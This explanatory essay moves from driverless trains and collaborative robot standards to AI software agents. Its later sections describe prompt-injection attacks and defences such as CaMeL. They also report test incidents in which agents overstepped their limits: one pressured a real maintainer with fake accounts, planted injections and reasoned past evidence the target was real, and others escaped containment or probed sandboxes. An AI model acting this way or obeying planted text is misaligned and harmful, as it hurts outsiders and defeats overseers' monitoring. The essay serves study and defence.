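Between June and September 2025, the Dutch train made 49 automatic runs between Hengelo and Enschede, covering about 392 km with a safety driver but no passengers on board. It used machine-learning software to detect people, trains, road vehicles and buffer stops. After some early faults, the train stopped at least 15 metres short of every obstacle. Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacles during the runs. The false alarms came from people standing behind the safety line on platforms and, on curves, from trains on the next track.

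These results apply to very favourable conditions. The obstacles were mostly buffer stops and parked trains, and the train ran at about 20 km/h, always in daylight. To measure how far away the software could detect people, the team used a mannequin in a reflective vest, since the train would mainly meet shunting staff. The measured distance may not apply to a trespasser in a dark coat. The team did at least ten runs with mannequins, but even ten detections in ten runs would be compatible with missing one person in four. On a separate set of labelled pictures, the software missed some obstacles, mainly distant ones and people in crowds.

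The train also reached 80 km/h on parts of the route, too fast to stop within its detection range. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a 30 km/h limit there, which would be safer but would greatly slow the service.

From April to early October 2025, the Czech signalling company AŽD ran its autonomous railbus EDITA with passengers for more than 3,000 km on a country line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov, at up to 60 km/h. A driver stayed on board because Czech law required one, according to Ground News' *The first autonomous train that will carry passengers has departed from Kopidlno*. AŽD reports no software faults and says the train stopped only for real obstacles, including a herd of sheep, a hare, a doe and a car that had ignored the signal at a level crossing.

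Stopping for the car was clearly right, but stopping for the hare is more debatable, since a train can't avoid every small animal and keep to a timetable. AŽD doesn't give the total number of stops. On a network whose trains cover 50,000 km a day, even one stop every 1,000 km would mean 50 a day, and somebody would have to decide each time whether the train could go on. The rate could differ on a busier network, which might have fewer sheep but more plastic bags on the track.

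### Approving a learned detector

European law gives a company three ways to show that a new railway system is safe enough. It can follow established codes of practice, compare the system with a similar one already proven in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. For obstacle detection, the similar system can be a human driver. Tagiew and Balaji, of a German government research centre, explain that cameras count as similar to eyes, so the comparison is fairly simple for a system that uses only ordinary cameras. Lidar has no human equivalent, so a company that adds it has to use another route to approval, even though the train may detect obstacles better.

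The comparison requires measurements of drivers, and few exist. German researchers therefore put 43 qualified drivers in simulators and told them to sound the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube near the track. They recorded 711 reaction times at different speeds, cube sizes and contrasts. However, the drivers met several cubes in half an hour, far more obstacles than in ordinary service, so they were probably more alert than usual. The cleaned data also omit how many cubes the drivers missed, which an assessor would most want to know.

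Requiring a detector only to match a driver is a reasonable standard for detection by itself, even though the driver avoids only 12% of collisions. Most of the other 88% happen because the train can't stop in time, and better detection would prevent only some of them. The comparison doesn't cover false alarms or the driver's work after a collision.

Companies also have to explain why a learned detector will keep working. Zeller and Schnitzer, two Siemens engineers, describe an attempt for a driverless regional train in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025). Their project, safe.trAIn, listed 22 ways in which learning could undermine safety, such as wrong labels or too little data, and tried to build a safety case by showing that it had dealt with each. For four of them it could not:

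- Artificial training pictures may differ from real ones in ways that matter.
- The detector may fail in rare cases.
- The detector may not indicate reliably when it is unsure.
- Conditions on the line may drift away from the training data.

The first of these is about how engineers train the detector, and the other three are about handling unfamiliar inputs, which is the reason for using a learned detector. The project set aside one further concern, that the right answer for a given input might change, reasoning that people won't evolve during the lifetime of a train. This holds for people's bodies, but what they wear and ride will change in that time.

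A larger German project, AutomatedTrain, avoided the problem by planning no safety function that relied on machine learning, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025). The train compares what its sensors detect with a digital map and reacts in the same way to anything on the track that shouldn't be there, without classifying it. Vancouver's SkyTrain takes the same approach at its platforms. This approach causes more needless stops, which the project kept tolerable by limiting the train to 40 km/h, with no passengers and no level crossings. After a stop, a person decides whether the train may restart.

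In September 2026, the AutomatedTrain project presented a Siemens train that had driven itself from a siding to a platform at a test centre. A second train ran on the Stuttgart suburban network, but its detector worked only in shadow mode, recording obstacles without controlling the train (Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026)). A Siemens executive concluded that fully automated driving "in open rail systems is feasible" (Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*), but the tests support a narrower claim, because neither train drove itself on the open network. Italian tests in March 2026 also took place in a controlled facility (FS News' *FS digital automated train trials at San Donato*).

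Railways are adding equipment beside the track again. *ATO GoA3/4 in the Czech Republic* (Kampík, 2026) describes a Czech level crossing where a fixed detector finds an obstacle in under 0.6 seconds and the signalling system then limits approaching trains to 10 km/h. Such a detector only has to watch one place, from close by, and can warn a train long before the train's own cameras could see the crossing.

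Copenhagen plans something similar on a much larger scale. It has ordered 226 trains to run its 170 km suburban network without drivers. Its operator considered platform doors too expensive and disruptive, so it plans to use detectors on the platforms to spot people on the track instead (Railway Gazette). The first driverless passenger service is planned by the end of 2030, and trains with drivers are due to share the network until 2038, according to Siemens. AŽD also wants to run a fully autonomous rural line in the Czech Republic by 2030, but this depends partly on a change in the law.

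### Robots beside people

Factory robots began to work outside their cages earlier, because a robot arm can stop within centimetres. Engineers have two main ways to let an arm work near people. It can keep its distance by slowing or stopping as someone approaches, or it can move gently enough that a collision does no serious harm. In 2016 a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, gave formulas for both.

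The distance is calculated much like that of a light curtain, except that the arm may also be moving towards the person. Take an arm moving at 1 metre per second, with a sensor and controller that need 0.1 seconds to react and brakes that need 0.3 seconds:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the robot | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.64 |
| Robot moves before braking | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 |
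| Robot moves while braking | 0.5 m/s on average × 0.3 s | 0.15 |
| Hand reaches ahead of the detected body | Allowance | 0.20 |
| Errors in measured positions | Allowance | 0.10 |
| **Total** | | **1.19** |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's own movement. Slowing the robot to 0.25 m/s, so that it stops in 0.1 seconds, still requires 0.66 metres. A faster sensor can help more than a slower robot. If the reaction took 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1, the total would rise from 1.19 metres to 2.23. The formula also assumes that people walk. If somebody ran at 3 m/s, the robot would need 1.75 metres instead of 1.19.

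The second method limits the force of a collision. If the robot's effective mass is m₁ and that of the body part is m₂, they collide as if a single mass μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) were running into a spring of stiffness k. All the energy goes into compressing the spring, so ½μv² = F²/2k, and the highest allowed speed is

v = F/√(μk).

For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 280 newtons for a brief impact. An arm with an effective mass of 15 kg may move at up to about 0.54 m/s. If a heavier part raises the effective mass to 40 kg, the limit falls to 0.40 m/s. Many jobs are too slow to be worthwhile at these speeds. The force limit also does not protect people from a robot holding a knife, because the blade concentrates the force on a tiny area.

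The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, deals with collaborative applications rather than collaborative robots, partly because even a gentle arm is unsafe when it carries a sharp tool. The new edition includes the rules for working beside people, which were previously in a separate specification. It also adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety, since someone who can raise a robot's speed limit over a network can remove a protection for the people near it.

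ISO 10218 doesn't cover service robots or household products in places open to the public. Factory employers can train their staff, forbid running and keep children out. A shop can't control its customers this way, and its robot may encounter someone running at 3 m/s. The standard has therefore relaxed its requirements for a physical boundary but still restricts who may enter.

### Machines that fall when they stop

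Cutting the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor is fail-safe as long as brakes hold its joints. But a humanoid collapses when the power goes off, because it has to keep moving its legs and body to stay upright.

A robot can be far more dangerous when it falls than when it works. If it is 1.7 metres tall, weighs 70 kg and topples like a pole, it releases about 580 joules, and its head hits the ground at about 7 m/s. The ISO/TS 15066 limit for contact with a person's chest corresponds to about 1.6 joules. People also have to stay further away from it than from a robot arm, since it can fall up to 1.7 metres in any direction. If the fall takes a second, someone walking towards the robot covers another 1.6 metres.

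Designers can have the robot kneel or sit before its power goes off. But kneeling needs working motors, sensors and balance software, and a fault in one of these may be why the robot has to stop. A separate, simpler balance controller could take over, as in Sha's Simplex design, if it does so before the robot has tipped too far to recover. A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids most of the problem, but it cannot climb stairs.

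The planned standard ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. In 2025 it was a working draft, with several rounds of comments and votes left before publication. Because it is for industrial robots, it won't cover humanoids used in homes.

### Two humanoid results from November 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A production line is a harder test than a laboratory, but it is still a controlled environment because the carmaker decides which parts reach a workstation and who works near it.

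DeepMind's previous model had more trouble with general handling. It succeeded in 76% of attempts to pick things up from a shelf, 68% from a table and 46% from the floor, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. With a different pair of hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The tasks differ from those at Mercedes-Benz, so the rise to 96% doesn't measure how much the model improved. Some of the rise may be due to the orderly setting.

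A 96% success rate would also be low for a conventional factory robot. If the humanoid handles one part a minute, it fails about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. Unless it can correct its own mistakes, someone has to walk up to it and correct them, as the victims of the early robot accidents were doing.

In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models, rather than models built for robots, on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That is impressive for a model that wasn't designed to control a body, though with 100 episodes the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 70%.

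Such a score also depends on how directly the model controls the motors. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. *Robot-Use Agents* notes long delays between commands and says this kind of control may be less reliable than established robot systems. If a model takes two seconds to choose its next command, a person can walk 3.2 metres in that time, so a faster system has to handle balance and emergency stops.

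The simulation was the more controlled of the two settings. It included only people the programmers had added, and a robot that fell couldn't hurt anyone.

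## Software agents on the open internet, 2023 to 2026

A language model can also act without a body. A software agent is a language model that reads pages and messages, runs programs and acts through its owner's accounts. An ordinary program connects the model to these tools and repeats a short cycle:

1. The program gives the model the owner's request and a record of everything that has happened so far.
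2. The model writes out an action, such as opening a page or sending an email.
3. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the record.

OpenAI connected ChatGPT to the web and to other companies' services in March 2023. The web is an open environment because nobody can list what an agent will read there, and because some of it comes from people who want to mislead the agent. A driverless taxi in a new district finds streets that were built for driving, but an agent looking for a cheap hotel may find a page that somebody wrote that morning to trick agents.

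### Prompt injection

Suppose an agent's owner asks it to compare three hotels. One hotel's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI agents to report that the other two have closed. A person can't see the instruction, but the model reads it in the same stream of text as the owner's request and may follow it.

This is prompt injection, in which a stranger plants text to make a model do what the stranger wants. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks on an agent's control flow, which give it a different task, from attacks on its data flow, which leave the task unchanged but supply false answers. The hotel's line attacks the data flow. A line telling the agent to send the owner's passport scan to a stranger would attack the control flow.

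Text planted by a stranger may get an agent to do anything its owner could have asked for. A stranger has less influence over a railway signal controlled by Robinson's track circuit, because the relay responds only to current in the rails. Painting "all clear" on a nearby fence has no effect. He can delay trains by laying a wire across the rails, which sets the signal to danger, but he can't clear a signal.

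Databases once had a similar weakness, when visitors to a website could type commands into a form meant for their names. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives both through the same input. Developers can mark which text comes from the owner and train the model to give it priority, but the model learns this only from examples and sometimes fails.

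An attacker's chance of manipulating a software agent with planted text depends on the agent's task and the number of attempts the attacker can make. In February 2026, Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Opus 4.6 in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The attacker was a program that kept adjusting its planted text. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of the test scenarios, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. It never succeeded in a set of coding tasks.

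If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 would almost always succeed. So some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, and an attacker will look for the easy ones.

In March 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, reported on a public competition in which people made 272,000 attempts to attack AI agents running on 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its reply gave the user no sign of it. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all 13.

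Even a 0.5% success rate is high for an attacker who can send the same email to 100,000 agents, since about 500 would follow its instructions. The actual number could be close to zero or far above 500, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistake.

Published defences have often been weaker than their reported results suggested. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 of them. In the original tests, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. KataGo's defences similarly worked against known attackers but failed against new ones.

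### Enclosing an agent that pays invoices

Because training leaves some attacks that work, engineers also build enclosures around agents. Suppose a bakery lets an agent read its mailbox and pay its suppliers from its bank account. A stranger emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to send $4,000 to a new account. Four common enclosures would each stop something different:

| Enclosure | What it stops | What can still happen |
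|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine, or sandbox | The agent reads or deletes the bakery's other files | The agent pays the stranger |
| List of permitted payees, with a daily limit of $2,000 | The agent pays the stranger | The agent pays the flour mill twice |
| Owner's approval for each payment | Whatever the owner notices | The owner approves a bad payment without reading it |
| A plan fixed before the agent reads any email | The agent takes a step that isn't in the plan | The agent pays the wrong amount |

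The sandbox gives little protection here because the agent needs access to the bank account to do its job. It would protect a coding agent much better, since most of that agent's work can stay inside the machine.

Approval is the natural choice for an irreversible step, but it makes the owner the kind of supervisor Bainbridge described. If the bakery pays 20 invoices a day, the owner approves about 5,000 a year. If one is fraudulent, she has to notice it after approving thousands of good ones. She will do better if the agent asks only about exceptions, such as a new payee or an unusually large amount. The approval screen should also take the account number from the bank, because the agent's summary could repeat the stranger's false information.

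The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, advises against giving the same agent private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. Any two together are fairly safe, because a stranger needs all three to steal the data. The bakery's agent has all three and would be of little use without them.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, instead separates the model that plans from the model that reads. When the owner asks for this month's flour bill to be paid, it works like this:

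1. A planning model sees only the owner's request. It writes a short program that finds the mill's latest email, extracts the amount, takes the mill's account number from the address book and pays.
2. A second model reads the email and returns a number. It has no access to the bank or any other tool.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before the payment, the software checks fixed rules. For example, the account number must come from the address book, and the owner must approve any amount over $1,000 that came from an email.

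The stranger's hidden instruction now reaches only the second model, which can't pay anyone. As with Sha's Simplex design, the protection doesn't depend on the neural network behaving well. But an email can still make the second model return $900 instead of $90, and the rules in this example would allow it.

A plan can also contain choices. If the program pays overdue bills today and leaves the others until Friday, an email that falsely calls a bill overdue makes the program pay it today. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents that give each other work, calls this branch steering. Untrusted text can select one of the planned branches but can't add a new one, so the designer has to make sure every branch is acceptable.

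Debenedetti and colleagues tested the CaMeL defense on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and office messages. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. This is a loss of about one in 12 of the tasks the agent could otherwise have done. CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive.

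The loss would be much greater for some kinds of work. If the owner asks the agent to do whatever the landlord's latest letter requires, the planning model can't write the steps because it isn't allowed to see the letter. CaMeL still lets strangers send messages to the mailbox, but it controls the list of actions. This works when the owner's request determines the steps in advance, but people often want an agent because they don't know the steps.

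The bakery's agent can stop more easily than a driverless taxi can, because an unpaid invoice can usually wait until the owner gets back.

### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The task was difficult, and the test lacked an important boundary. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

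In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 looked for a way into the simulated network through a real, public software project unrelated to the test. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted prompt injections aimed at other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

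Nobody had tricked Mythos 5 or told it to deceive anyone. For the maintainer, it was the opponent.

AISI had deliberately left the internet connected so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It already used detailed network controls in its other tests, but for these it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also did not monitor the runs in real time. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

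Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models were told during testing that they were in a simulation without internet access, although an outside partner's faulty set-up had connected them. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of containment in tests. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

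Mythos 5 could reach the maintainer because the boundary was missing, but that doesn't explain why it attacked, since every model in the test had the same access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The other six models did so in one of their 79 runs (about 1%).

In some runs, agents went beyond the intended limits because faulty instructions led them to conclude that they couldn't succeed otherwise. Agents also did this in some runs where they had what they needed to complete the task.

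In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If that had been a reasonable mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. Just before the attack, they edited the model's summary of its work so far to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

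With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. It cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution and that this project must therefore be part of it, which assumes the conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments, all of which favoured carrying on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded whatever conclusions let the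 model finish its tasks, though they lacked the training details to check this.

A monitor that relies on an agent's explanation of its actions can fail for the same reason as the agent (a common-cause failure). Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made the actions look legitimate. The alarm that ended AISI's test came from network traffic, which doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

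AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. That is right for a test, because its purpose is to find out how a model behaves. It doesn't excuse harmful behavior by the model, since an agent in ordinary use will often have internet access and no tester overseeing it.

### Do abler models need less enclosure?

One view is that enclosures are a temporary aid. A bookkeeper doesn't need a list of permitted websites because she understands what her employer would object to, and a sufficiently capable and well-trained model might too. The strictest enclosures also prevent useful work. On this view, developers should put most of their effort into the model and remove restrictions as it improves, as engineers did once self-driving cars could recognise pedestrians.

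The opposing view is that people give more reliable agents more access, so the possible damage grows with reliability. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 tasks and loses $100 each time, an average of 10 cents a task. Its successor is ten times as reliable, so its owner trusts it with $10,000. The average loss is now $1 a task, and an attacker who finds a weakness can take the whole $10,000.

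Järviniemi and colleagues provide some evidence for each side. They put eight models into 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

| Developer | Share of runs with an attempted delivery, by model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 7%; GPT-6 Astra: 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8: 8%; Mythos 5: 60%; Opus 5: 1%; Mythos 5.1: 0.3%; Opus 5.5: 0% |

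OpenAI's models attacked more often with each release. The attack rate of Anthropic's models rose steeply with Mythos 5 and then fell almost to zero, so more capable models do not necessarily behave worse. But when GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A more capable model with the same tendencies would get past more of those obstacles.

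The test itself may also partly explain the later Claude models' low rates. Their reasoning mentioned that somebody might be testing their conduct far more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. The OpenAI figures are uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated, so the model might act differently on a real project.

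These were all tests with safeguards turned off, and AISI found no clear sign of similar activity in ordinary use. At least one milder case has occurred outside a test. Anthropic (2026) cites an autonomous agent that had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent needed only permission to publish text, which few owners would consider dangerous.

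More capable agents can find gaps in a sandbox that earlier ones missed. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member, despite measures meant to prevent this. Sandboxes therefore have to improve along with the models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the year's incidents.

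For now, the evidence favours keeping the enclosures, at least around irreversible actions. The best models resist most single attacks, but an attacker can keep trying, and nobody can yet tell how much of a model's good behaviour in tests will carry over outside them. As models improve, the case for relaxing the limits is stronger for work that is easy to check and reverse, such as drafting a reply or editing a copy of a file. The bakery could let its agent read the landlord's letter and decide what to do about it, as long as a separate program still controls who gets paid.
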